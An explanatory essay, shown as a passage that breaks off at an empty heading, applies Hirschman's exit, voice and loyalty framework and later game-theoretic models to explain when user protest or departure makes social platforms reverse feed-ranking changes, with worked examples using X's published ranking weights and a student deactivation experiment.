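# When user exit and voice change how platforms rank feeds

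## What exit, voice and loyalty mean, and how a feed is ranked

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X. On most large platforms, software chooses and orders the posts, and the company that runs the platform often changes the rules the software follows. Users sometimes protest, with very uneven results. In 2016 Instagram announced that it would rank posts by predicted interest instead of showing them in chronological order. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against the plan, but Instagram went ahead. In July 2022 users complained about Instagram's test of full-screen posts and the growing number of posts from accounts they did not follow. Within weeks Instagram dropped the test and showed fewer posts from such accounts.

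### Hirschman's argument

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a general account of such outcomes in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He started from the observation that quality sometimes falls in every firm, association and government without anyone intending it. Managers could usually fix the problem if they noticed it and cared enough, and Hirschman wanted to know what makes them notice and care.

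Hirschman identified two forces, exit and voice. Exit is when customers stop buying or members leave. Voice is when they stay and try to change things by complaining to the managers, going over the managers' heads or protesting to anyone who will listen. He placed exit in economics because it needs no words. A shopper who switches brands never meets the old brand's manager, the choice is a plain yes or no, and the firm sees the result in its sales figures. Any improvement in the product that follows is a by-product of many private decisions, as with Adam Smith's invisible hand. He placed voice in politics. It ranges from "faint grumbling to violent protest", requires people to state their views openly, and has results that nobody can predict. Voice also carries more information, because a complaint usually comes with a reason, unlike a cancelled order.

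Hirschman thought that economists undervalued voice out of professional habit. His example was Milton Friedman's proposal to give parents vouchers to spend at a school of their choice. Friedman had written that parents could then express their views about schools directly, by moving their children, and Hirschman replied that expressing a view directly means saying what it is.

Exit affects managers through lost revenue. Hirschman described this link as a management reaction function, which relates the amount of business lost to how much of the lost quality managers restore. If only a few customers leave, managers do nothing, because the loss is too small to notice or worry about. If a moderate number leave, managers find the fault and fix it. If very many leave at once, the firm runs out of money before any repair can take effect, so a market in which every customer reacted instantly to every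 lapse would bankrupt firms that could have recovered. A firm therefore does best with a mix of alert customers, who leave early and so make managers aware of the problem, and inert ones, who keep paying while managers fix it.

The effect of exit depends on who leaves as well as how many. Hirschman studied the Nigerian railways, which served their customers badly even where trains should have had every advantage, such as when carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. The railways did not improve when trucks competed for this trade, although standard economic reasoning suggests that competition should have forced them to. Their managers could rely on the state to cover losses, so losing shippers did not frighten them. The shippers who minded bad service most, and would have complained the most, were also the first to move to the trucks, so exit weakened voice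 without pushing the managers to improve.

The same thing happens in state schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education and can afford private schools move their children there. The school might have coped with losing pupils, but it has more trouble replacing the parents who would have come to meetings, written to the authorities and known exactly what had gone wrong.

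When quality falls, the most valuable customers may leave first, because the fall affects each customer like a price rise of a different size. An actual price rise drives out the people who were barely willing to pay the old price. Suppose two customers each pay 100 for a service that the first values at 110 and the second at 200. Raising the price by 20 drives out only the first. Suppose instead that the price stays at 100 and quality falls, making the service worth 5 less to the first customer, who hardly notices, and 120 less to the second, who came for the quality. Then only the second leaves. Hirschman called such goods connoisseur goods. The pattern depends on there being a better alternative, usually at a higher price, that the customers who care most about quality are able to switch to.

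Hirschman argued that a little competition might sometimes leave an organisation's remaining customers worse off than a tighter monopoly would, because it lets the people most likely to fight for improvements leave. Economists usually worry about monopolists that exploit their customers to the full, but he also described the "lazy monopoly", an incompetent organisation that welcomes a little competition because it draws away the most demanding customers. He put the post office in this class, since people in a hurry could telephone or send a telegram and so never fought for faster letters. Similarly, he noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their political opponents to go into exile, where they made less trouble.

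If easy exit reduces voice, customers with few alternatives should complain more. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, and they tested it on tweets to the major US airlines. People tweeted more when quality got worse. But an airline can answer a single annoyed passenger with an apology or a voucher, so the result applies more to everyday complaints than to a campaign against a company's policy.

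Loyalty is the third term of the title. Hirschman meant by it an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave and readier to speak up. A loyal member puts up with a bad spell in the expectation that somebody, perhaps the member, will put things right. Loyalty matters most among the people who would otherwise go first, since it keeps them in place long enough to be heard. It also eases a tension in the scheme. The chance to leave makes people less inclined to bother with voice, yet voice has more force when managers know that the speaker could leave. The most effective critic is one who can go and has not gone yet. (Some later writers use "loyalty" for simply staying and putting up with a change, which is a thinner idea.)

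Hirschman later thought he had biased his comparison of exit and voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay with the same main title as the book, he recalled treating exit as generally free of cost unless loyalty was present, and voice as costly in time, effort and perhaps money. He now accepted that the cost of voice can turn into a benefit, and he counted this among the situations in which people had underrated voice. The correction matters for social media, where complaining in public is already a large part of what users do for pleasure.

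### How a ranking score works

The feed a user complains about is usually the result of simple arithmetic. This is easiest to see on X, formerly Twitter, which has published much of its ranking code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system first collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others are recommended content, meaning posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, chosen because they resemble what the person has responded to before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts the person has blocked or muted.

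Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this person is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in its code documentation, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, watching a video, lingering over the post and following its author. Four are negative: marking the post as "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok, a model made by the AI company xAI. X says the model has replaced every relevance rule that engineers wrote by hand, along with most other rules of thumb.

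The last step combines the estimates. The system multiplies the probability of each action by a number, the weight, which expresses how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Friendly actions have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, so a post the person would probably report ranks lower. The system then makes adjustments, such as lowering the scores of further posts by an author who already has one near the top, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

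X added the working values of its weights to its published code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026). The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), written for people who want a larger audience on X, lists a weight of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 each for a reply, a quotation and a share by direct message, 4 for a new follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

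This example compares two posts competing for the top place in one person's feed, using only three actions (liking, replying and copying the link to send to someone). The first post is a friend's holiday photograph, which the person will probably like and may reply to. The second is a stranger's clip of a clever repair, which the person probably won't like or reply to but may well share. The weights below are the ones X published, and the probabilities are invented.

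| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Clip: probability | Clip: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| **Score** | | | **0.42** | | **0.48** |

The stranger's clip ranks first. If the company halves the weight of a copied link from 20 to 10 and changes nothing else, the photograph loses 0.01 and scores 0.41, while the clip loses 0.20 and scores 0.28, so the photograph moves ahead. The clip ranks first only if the weight is above about 16.8, where the two posts tie. The order changes even though the posts and the person's taste stay the same. One edit of this kind can move friends' posts down and strangers' posts up for millions of users, most of whom will know only that their feed feels different.

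The example also shows that a weight alone is a poor guide to influence. A copied link counts 40 times as much as a like, yet likes contribute ten times as much as copied links to the photograph's score, because the person is 400 times as likely to press "like" as to copy the link. The Space Lab also notes that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer and are not points that a post collects each time somebody presses a button. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analysed the code that Twitter published in 2023 and explained that a post with twice the score does not reach twice as many people. Reach depends on how users respond and on how the system then responds to them, and only the company can measure that, by experiment.

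The model learns the probabilities from users' past behavior, but the company sets the weights. Twitter kept the weights out of the main code in 2023 because it adjusted them so often, and it had already revised the published file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis appeared. The August 2026 release goes further, but X still decides how much to disclose. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. Publishing the weights also doesn't give users any say over them. The company still decides whether to change the ranking, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* attributes one such change to the platform's owner.

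Other platforms follow the same pattern with different predictions and goals. Cooper and Arnao, two researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describe Facebook and Instagram as predicting how likely a person is to tap, watch or otherwise respond, and TikTok as aiming at the time people spend in the app and whether they keep coming back. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, choosing "Show more" temporarily raises the score of a post and of posts like it, and "Show less" temporarily lowers it. These buttons adjust only one user's feed and leave the formula the same for everyone, so anyone who objects to the formula still has Hirschman's two options, leaving or complaining.

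### Where platforms differ from Hirschman's firms

Hirschman's customers pay for what they get, so when one leaves, the company loses money at once and its managers see the loss in the accounts. Most people pay nothing to use a social platform, which earns its money from advertisers who pay for their attention. Exit still costs the platform something, because a person who leaves sees no advertisements, and so does partial exit, when a person stays but scrolls or posts less. But a user who is furious about a change and spends as long in the app as before costs it nothing in the short run. Cooper and Arnao argue that this arrangement also distorts a platform's priorities. Because the platform cannot earn more by charging users for a better feed, it has a strong incentive to raise what advertisers will pay, and only serious competition for users would push it the other way. Their claim is about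 incentives, and advertisers and users may still want the same thing in some cases. In the management reaction function, measured use therefore takes the place of sales, and managers will count a change that annoys people but keeps them scrolling as a success.

The other difference is that people come to a social platform mostly for the other people on it. A shipper who moved from the Nigerian railways to a truck left the trains no worse for the shippers who stayed, but when someone stops posting, their friends' feeds get a little poorer, which may send some of those friends away too. The same dependence also keeps people on a platform, because a user who would prefer another service gains little by moving there alone. Economists call this lock-in. It tends to keep losses in the first of Hirschman's three stretches, where managers can ignore them, but if departures start to lead to more departures,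 losses may pass through the middle stretch quickly. The school is a closer parallel than the railway, since pupils are part of what a school offers to other pupils.

Hirschman's firms decline by accident, whereas most changes to a ranking formula are deliberate. His managers have been careless and would rather have kept quality up, so exit and voice help them by showing that something is wrong. Complaints about a feed can be useful in the same way when engineers introduce a fault or badly misjudge what users will tolerate. But whoever chose a new weight usually had test results and expected some grumbling, so complaints may tell the company nothing new. To get the change withdrawn, users have to make it do the company more harm than good. Political scientists who later rewrote Hirschman's scheme as a game also started from a deliberate act, in which a government has taken something from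 a citizen and waits to see what the citizen will do.

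## A model of when a platform gives in to complaints

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents one such game. It shows when a citizen who has lost a benefit to the government, for example through a higher tax, will leave, protest or put up with the loss, and when the government will back down. The game also applies to social media if we replace the government with a platform and the citizen with a group of users. The tax becomes a ranking change that earns the platform money and makes the feed worse for the group.

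### The moves and the payoffs

The game begins after the platform has made the change. The group's lost benefit and the platform's gain are each set to 1. The group moves first and can leave, accept the change or complain. If it complains, the platform either gives in and restores the old ranking, or ignores the complaint. If the platform ignores it, the group then leaves or stays, so the game can end in five ways.

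| Ending | Group's payoff | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The group leaves at once | E | 1 |
| The group accepts the change and stays | 0 | 1 + L |
| The group complains and the platform gives in | 1 − c | L |
| The group complains, the platform ignores it, the group leaves | E − c | 1 |
| The group complains, the platform ignores it, the group stays | −c | 1 + L |

E is the value to the group of leaving, c is the effort or risk of complaining, and L is the value to the platform of keeping the group. The group's payoff is zero if it accepts the new ranking. E = 0.3 means leaving would make up for 30% of what the change took away, and a negative E means leaving would be worse than accepting the new feed. L = 2 means keeping the group is worth twice as much to the platform as what it gains from the change. Each side compares only its own payoffs, so the model doesn't require comparing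 users' annoyance with the company's money.

Clark and colleagues count a citizen as exiting whenever she accepts the change but alters her behaviour to make the best of it, for instance by moving her savings or working less. This includes partial exit, so E can be above zero for people who would never delete the app. Their "loyal" citizens stay and change nothing because they have no better option.

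The game can be solved by working back from the last decision. A group whose complaint has failed leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays, since it loses c either way. The platform can foresee this. If E is 0 or less, the platform ignores the group, because it gets 1 + L instead of the L it would get by giving in. If E is above 0, ignoring the group drives it away and the platform gets 1, so the platform gives in only if L is greater than 1.

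The group can foresee the platform's answer in turn. If the answer will be no, complaining only subtracts c from what the group would get anyway, and it leaves or stays without a word. If the answer will be yes, complaining brings 1 − c, and the group complains unless leaving is worth more than that. A complaint therefore succeeds only when

L > 1 and 0 < E ≤ 1 − c.

A group with E above 0 has a credible exit threat, and a platform with L above 1 depends on that group. Clark and colleagues call a government with L of 1 or less autonomous. Dependence varies by group, so the same platform can depend on its best-known creators and be autonomous towards most other people. E also varies with the situation, since it depends partly on whether a user's friends would move too.

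### Four groups of users

Suppose four groups use the same photo app, with the invented values below. The three payoff columns show what each group would end up with after each opening move.

| Group | E | c | L | If it leaves | If it stays silent | If it complains | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | Complains and wins |
| Families | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Stays and gets nothing |
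| Teenagers | 0.95 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 | Leaves silently |
| Occasional visitors | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | Leaves silently |

The photographers know of another tolerable app, and the platform values keeping them (2) more than the proceeds of the change (1), so it gives in when they complain. The platform values the families just as much, but they would not leave because all their relatives are on the app, so it can ignore their complaints and keep both them and the proceeds. The teenagers could have got the old feed back by complaining, but they leave because a rival app already gives them almost everything they lost and complaining takes effort. The occasional visitors have the same alternative as the photographers, but the platform does not give in to them because it earns more from the change than from keeping them.

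Anyone who judged only by behaviour would misread several of these groups. The teenagers and the visitors do the same thing, although the platform would have listened to the teenagers and not to the visitors. The families' silence doesn't show that they like the new ranking, or that the platform could do without them. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with East Germany, where most people had stayed quiet for decades and most observers thought the government fairly independent of its citizens. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. People then protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. In the game's terms, the government had depended on its citizens all along (L was above 1), and the change was in their exit option (E).

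Thus the people with nowhere else to go have the most to gain from a successful complaint but the least influence. But Clark and colleagues point out that a responsive government isn't necessarily a good one. If the benefit it took away was an unfair advantage, it is right to ignore the complaint. On a platform, users who had learned to exploit an old ranking formula would have good reason to campaign for its return.

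The platform's side of the game needs one adjustment, because a ranking formula usually applies to everyone. Suppose the app earns 100 a month under the old ranking, 10 of it from the photographers, and the change raises its income from every group by a fifth. The change brings in 2 more from the photographers, and losing them would cost 12, so L is 12/2 = 6. But if the platform can restore the old ranking only for everybody, it gives up 20 to save 12. L is then 12/20 = 0.6, and the platform keeps the new ranking and loses the photographers. A valuable group can therefore be too small to reverse a change that applies to all users. The company would much rather give the photographers a separate setting, if it can do so cheaply.

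Whether a platform backs down also depends on how much it values later income. In a version of the game about taxation, Clark and colleagues let the government collect the higher tax once before a taxpayer with movable wealth takes that wealth elsewhere. The government backs down only if it values a dollar next period at no less than 1 − (low tax rate ÷ high tax rate) of a dollar now. For rates of 10% and 12%, the threshold is about 0.17. A company that expected a whole group to leave for good over a change of that size would therefore back down unless it gave almost no weight to income after the current month. So when a platform refuses, the reason is less likely to be impatience than a belief that few people will leave, or that the change will earn more elsewhere than the company would lose from their leaving.

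### Changes that never launch

A company that could foresee all this would have no reason to take something from the photographers and then give it back. Clark and colleagues therefore add a first move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit, and they assume that protest itself harms the government as well as the citizen. They also assume that E is below 1, since otherwise the citizen would leave no matter what the government did.

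If the platform takes from the photographers, it will have to give in and will end up with 2 minus whatever it loses in the fuss, when it could have had 2 by doing nothing. If it takes from the teenagers, it will end up with 1 instead of 2. So it takes only from the families, which brings it 3 instead of 2, and from the visitors, which brings it 1 instead of 0.5. The photographers and teenagers keep their feed without having to ask. Clark and colleagues conclude that the most powerful people are the least likely to be seen using their power, and they cite the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family of great wealth and political influence whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

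This makes the public record of protests a biased sample. Suppose a company considers 100 changes to its ranking. It drops 30 because it expects too many valuable users to leave, launches 70, and withdraws 3 of those after an outcry. An outsider sees 3 of 70 changes withdrawn, or about 4%, although users' ability to leave decided 33 cases out of 100. The visible reversals also partly reflect the company's misjudgments of how much users minded or how easily they could leave. Instagram's retreat in July 2022 fits this pattern, since the company was still testing full-screen posts and may have been trying to find out both. Scholars of war face the same problem. A crisis occurs only after deterrence has failed, so a study limited to crises will make deterrence look weak.

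Because of the selection effect, counts of reversals understate users' power, but the effect alone doesn't tell us by how much. A company that launches a change without protest may have avoided everything its users would have fought, or it may have no reason to fear them. Only its records of what it tested and dropped could show which is true. Companies also drop changes for many other reasons, such as cost or technical faults, so crediting users with every dropped change would overstate their power.

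### Why people protest in vain

In the basic game people complain only when they will win, and in the extended game nobody complains, because the platform never provokes anyone who could make it back down. Real users, however, complain constantly and usually get nothing, like the people who signed the 2016 petition against Instagram's ranked feed. Even a reply is uncommon. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman report in *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* that US airlines replied to about 21% of 3.48 million tweets, and to about 36% of the tweets sent to their own accounts. Many of those tweets may not have been complaints, but people evidently keep tweeting with little prospect of a reply.

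Clark and colleagues attribute failed protests to incomplete information. Suppose the photographers don't know whether the platform depends on them, and they put the probability that it does at p. If they complain, they get 1 − c with probability p, and otherwise the platform ignores them and they leave with E − c. Complaining is better than leaving at once when p is greater than c ÷ (1 − E), which for the photographers is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%. If complaining means signing an online petition and c is only 0.001, p only has to exceed 1 in 700. When complaining takes so little effort, many protests should therefore fail, even among people who calculate carefully.

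The platform may also be uncertain about E. If it thinks the group would leave with probability q, it does better to give in when q is at least 1 ÷ L, or one half when L = 2. The families can then win by protesting as loudly as people who could leave, as long as the company can't tell the difference. Clark and colleagues advise citizens who can't leave to do nothing that reveals this. That is hard on a platform, because the company records how often each person opens the app and for how long.

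Uncertainty about the platform leads to a testable prediction. A group that complains and fails should then leave, or at least use the app less, because it would rather leave than accept the change. If people sign a petition, lose and carry on using the app exactly as before, they were either bluffing or complaining for some other reason.

One such reason is the benefit that Hirschman later saw in voice itself. He changed his mind after the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and the shooting of students at Kent State University. Taking part in a campaign for a policy, he wrote, is the next best thing to having the policy. Nobody can know how much protest is enough, and a person who feels strongly can make up for the uncertain result by being certain of having taken part.

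In the game, this makes c negative. If it is −0.05 for everyone, all four groups complain. The photographers win as before. The teenagers now win too, because complaining brings them 1.05 and leaving only 0.95. The families complain and stay, and the visitors complain and then leave. The platform responds to the families and visitors as it would have before, because c does not enter its own payoffs. When people enjoy complaining, they protest more, but the platform learns less from it, because people who would never leave now complain as much as people who would.

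Hirschman expected people to enjoy taking part in protest mainly where a public interest is at stake. People stop buying a food that tastes worse, but they protest against one that is a health hazard. On that reasoning, a campaign about what a feed does to children should draw more people who enjoy taking part than a campaign about the size of the pictures. The wide protest over Instagram's full-screen posts suggests that this distinction is less clear on social media, where an angry post also entertains the poster's followers.

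Protesters may also be addressing someone other than the platform. Clark and colleagues mention people who protest without hope of success to show possible allies that they will make sacrifices for the cause. Hirschman describes a campaign aimed at General Motors in 1970 and 1971, in which outside citizens' groups won over students and faculty at large private universities that held shares in the company. The universities came under pressure to use their influence as owners. A social media campaign can address advertisers, journalists or regulators in the same way.

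The basic game leaves out lasting damage from protest. Clark and colleagues reason that protest harms the government equally whichever answer it gives, so the harm can't affect the answer. That holds for an outcry that is over by the time the company responds, but not if bad publicity or pressure from advertisers continues until the company gives in. Suppose this continuing damage would lower the platform's payoff by 1.2 if it ignored the families. Ignoring them would then bring 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and giving in would bring 2, so the platform gives in even though the families have nowhere to go. Protest of this kind can succeed without any threat to leave, provided the lasting damage is greater than what the change earns the platform. The platform is then responding to people outside the group, some of whom, such as advertisers, can credibly threaten to leave.

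The little effort it takes to sign, and users' uncertainty about how the company will respond, are enough to explain one large petition that fails. They explain less well why the same people protest change after change and never leave, since by then they should have learned how the company responds. A better explanation is that these people enjoy taking part, as Hirschman suggested, or that they are protesting to an outside audience.

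### Loyalty as attachment

Clark, Golder and Golder's game has no loyalty in Hirschman's sense, but an earlier game, from Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), does. In it, an organisation's leaders and members divide a benefit worth 1. The members can first organise, which reduces their payoff by w. If they don't, the leaders make a single offer, and the members either accept it or leave. If they do, the two sides bargain and split evenly whatever they gain by avoiding a breakup. If the members leave, they get u and the leaders get v, where u + v is less than 1.

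Unorganised members get exactly u, because the leaders offer just enough to keep them. Organised members get (1 + u − v) ÷ 2, minus the cost w. Organising pays if

w < (1 − u − v) ÷ 2.

Suppose a platform has v = 0.2 and organising costs its users 0.2. If the only rival is poor and u is 0.2, silent users get 0.2, while organised users get 0.5 and keep 0.3 after the cost, so users organise. If the rival improves and u rises to 0.6, silent users get 0.6, while organised users get 0.7 and keep 0.5. Users now stay silent and get 0.6, which is more than the 0.3 they kept by organising when the rival was poor.

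This explains how easier exit can weaken voice, as Hirschman feared, and still get people better treatment. An exit option strengthens users who have already organised, but it also makes organising less worthwhile. By contrast, the more the platform would lose from a departure (the lower v is), the more users stand to gain by organising. Gehlbach cites Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly accepted long delays in their wages. Many worked for employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers left.

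Gehlbach shows that attachment can enter this model in two ways, with opposite effects on members. It can act as a tax on exit, lowering u because leaving feels like a betrayal, as it does for people who love a platform and put up with anything from it. If affection for an app lowers u from 0.6 to 0.2, its users start to organise, as Hirschman predicted, but they end up with 0.3 instead of 0.6. Attachment can also act as a subsidy to voice, lowering w because people feel a duty to fight for the platform. If w falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while u stays at 0.2, organised users keep 0.4 instead of 0.3.

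In the model, leaders always gain when organising becomes harder, because they prefer making an offer to bargaining. Making exit harder can help or hurt them, because members will accept less but are more likely to organise. Gehlbach notes that the East German government suppressed dissent while encouraging some of its loudest critics to emigrate.

Gehlbach also allows the two sides to settle on anything between 0 and 1, whereas in the game of Clark, Golder and Golder the government gives back everything or nothing. The bargaining version is closer to what platforms do when they offer a partial retreat, but it has a weakness when users have poor alternatives. Even users with u = 0 would get 0.4 by organising, because the model assumes they leave if talks fail. Clark, Golder and Golder doubt that such users would leave, and a platform that knows they will stay has no need to offer them anything.

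### Whether people with no way out have influence

Both models tie influence to the possibility of leaving. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa disputes this in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022). He agrees that citizens have power when exit is easy, but argues that they also have power when it is very hard, because people who can't escape a problem individually are more likely to fight it together. In his account, citizens have the least power when leaving is too hard to be a threat but still possible enough to make them less willing to organise.

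Schoppa objects that Clark, Golder and Golder leave out the hardest part of politics. They acknowledge setting aside the problem of collective action, in which each person hopes that others will do the protesting. Schoppa thinks exit costs directly affect that problem. He gives the example of a dictator who wants to multiply the price of water by five. Everybody needs water and nobody can buy it elsewhere, so the increase hits everyone at once, and each person can expect the neighbours to join a protest. Long-standing ties also help people organise, and these grow where people seldom move away. Rulers don't know in advance how much people will bear. They learn this from the first signs of organisation, and may back down long before anyone could overthrow them.

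There is evidence that people who find it hard to leave complain more. Hirschman reported a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status and in similar areas to respond to neighbourhood problems with voice. He put this down to housing segregation, which made it harder for them to move. He also pointed to the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972, when party members far from the political centre, with no other party to go to, imposed their candidate. The airline tweets that Gans and colleagues studied also support this. Only the nominations show people getting what they wanted, and they got it through a procedure that bound the party. The survey and the tweets measure voice, which Gehlbach warns against treating as the same thing as influence.

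Another study also finds that members with a middling exit option are in the weakest position. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) models a federation whose member governments enforce the rules by retaliating against violators. Retaliation also hurts the governments that carry it out, and a government with a tolerable alternative would leave rather than go through it. This leaves only mild punishments, so more governments break the rules and the union becomes worth less to every member, including the one with the alternative. In this model, an exit option helps its holder only if it is better than membership. However, the model is about how members treat each other, so it applies better to a volunteer-run forum than to a dispute between users and a company.

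Schoppa's argument fits platforms in some respects. A change to a ranking formula quickly reaches millions of people, as a rise in the price of water does, and the platform gives them a place to find one another. Companies also misjudge their users, and when they do, an early outcry can work without any threat behind it, as with Hirschman's careless managers.

The model fits less well when the change is deliberate and profitable. A feed is not a necessity like water, so a person who dislikes it can look at it less, which relieves the annoyance and weakens the urge to campaign. Most users are therefore in Schoppa's middle zone, able to cut back but unable to leave without losing touch with their friends. Users who earn their living on a platform come closest to having no way out. Schoppa's strongest cases involve governments that need votes, and users can't vote out a platform's management.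 Platforms can also measure reactions by experiment, so they depend less on protest for information than a ruler guessing what farmers can bear.

The two accounts disagree about what happens when users' alternative improves from hopeless to mediocre. In the game of Clark, Golder and Golder, users of a platform that depends on them gain influence as soon as E rises above 0. Schoppa would expect them to lose influence at first, because some of the people who would have led the protest now have somewhere else to go.

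## Leaving: why network effects keep dissatisfied users in place

The value of leaving a social platform (E in Clark, Golder and Golder's game) depends largely on how many other people leave too, because a platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This network effect can lock in a whole population that would rather be elsewhere.

### How many others have to move

Suppose a user's payoff from a platform is the quality of its feed and tools plus 4 times the share of the user's contacts who are on it. (All the numbers here are invented.) A redesign cuts the old platform's quality from 3 to 1. A rival has a quality of 2, but moving there lowers a user's payoff by 0.5 because of the effort and lost settings. Everyone starts on the old platform, so the redesign lowers each user's payoff from 3 + 4 = 7 to 1 + 4 = 5.

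A person who moves alone gets 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If everyone moves, each person gets 2 + 4 − 0.5 = 5.5. They would all be slightly better off on the rival, but whoever moves first loses 3.5 compared with staying.

| Share of contacts on the rival | Payoff from staying | Payoff from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 43.75% | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 5.5 |

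If s is the share who have moved, staying brings 5 − 4s and moving brings 1.5 + 4s, so moving is better once s is above 3.5 ÷ 8, or about 44%. A user therefore benefits from moving only if they expect to find more than that share of their contacts on the rival. The table also shows that a migration that stalls near the tipping share leaves everybody worse off, since people on both platforms then get about 3.25, down from 5 before it started.

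With the old quality of 3, the tipping share would have been about 69%, so the redesign has made a mass departure much easier to start. But the company's managers see no loss as long as nobody leaves.

In Clark, Golder and Golder's terms, the redesign took away 2, so E is (1.5 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1.75 for a person who moves alone and (5.5 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.25 for a group that moves together. Individually, these users are like the families in the photo app, whom the company can safely ignore. If they could commit to leaving together, they would have a credible exit threat, and a platform that depended on them would give in. Schoppa's complaint that the game leaves out collective action therefore applies to exit as well as protest, because users have to organise before they can credibly threaten to leave.

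The tipping share depends on three things: the rival's lead in quality (a), the cost of moving (m) and the value of the network (n). It equals

½ − (a − m) ÷ 2n.

In the example, the tipping share is ½ − 0.5 ÷ 8, or 43.75%. If the network were worth 1 instead of 4, the share would be 25%, and if the network were worth less than 0.5, people would leave without waiting for anyone. Because a more valuable network raises the tipping share, users tend to have less power over a platform as it grows. But the network that matters to each person is their own contacts. Thirty people who talk mainly to each other can move once 13 of the other 29 have left or promised to leave, whatever the millions of other users do.

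### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

The users in this example are stuck because they can't agree to go somewhere better. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies a more extreme possibility, in which people use a platform even though they would be better off if nobody used it.

Researchers ran online experiments with US college students, about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram in August and September. They told the students that they planned to pay people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and asked each student to name a price in three situations. In the first, the student would deactivate alone. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all other participating students at the same university to deactivate for money. In the third, the student would decide whether all participating students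 deactivated or none did, and could either ask for money or give some up to make everyone deactivate.

To get honest prices, the researchers told students that a computer would draw an offer and that they would be invited, at that price, only if it was high enough for them. A student who named too high a price therefore risked losing an offer worth taking, and naming a low price did not reduce the payment. The results below are from Bursztyn and colleagues' November 2024 manuscript, and the first four rows cover active users.

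| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment asked to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment asked when the others have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Would give up money for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents, users or not, who would prefer this | 57% | 58% |

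The fall from the first row to the second is the network effect. Users valued TikTok 29% less, and Instagram 21% less, when they expected many fellow students to be gone. The change is larger in the third row, where students who had wanted money to quit were on average willing to pay to have themselves and other students leave together. Among Instagram users who preferred a world without it, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. Among TikTok users who preferred a world without it, 40% mentioned this fear, 33% addiction and 31% entertainment.

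This kind of trap is harder to escape than the one in the worked example, where nobody has a reason to go back once everyone has moved to the rival. In the experiment, about 70% of users still wanted to be paid to stay off the platform when the others were leaving, so most would be tempted to return after a joint departure. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by using the platform whatever the others do, and they doubt that helping people coordinate would be enough.

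To test whether students disliked technology companies in general, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps such as Google Maps. Students valued those apps even when the alternative was that nobody had them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The joint departure required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and it never happened because no university came close. Instagram respondents had put its chances at about 45%. The results for TikTok also depend on the question, since 60% of its users would give up money for everyone to take a four-week break but only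 33% wanted a world without TikTok. The median Instagram user still wanted to be paid $10 to accept a joint break.

Even with these limits, the experiment undermines the usual assumption that people who use a platform approve of it. A student who demands $55 to give up TikTok for a month seems to value it highly, yet may be among the 60% who would pay to see it switched off. But the students were judging whether they wanted the platforms to exist, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their dislike came from the way the feeds rank posts.

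### How one departure leads to another

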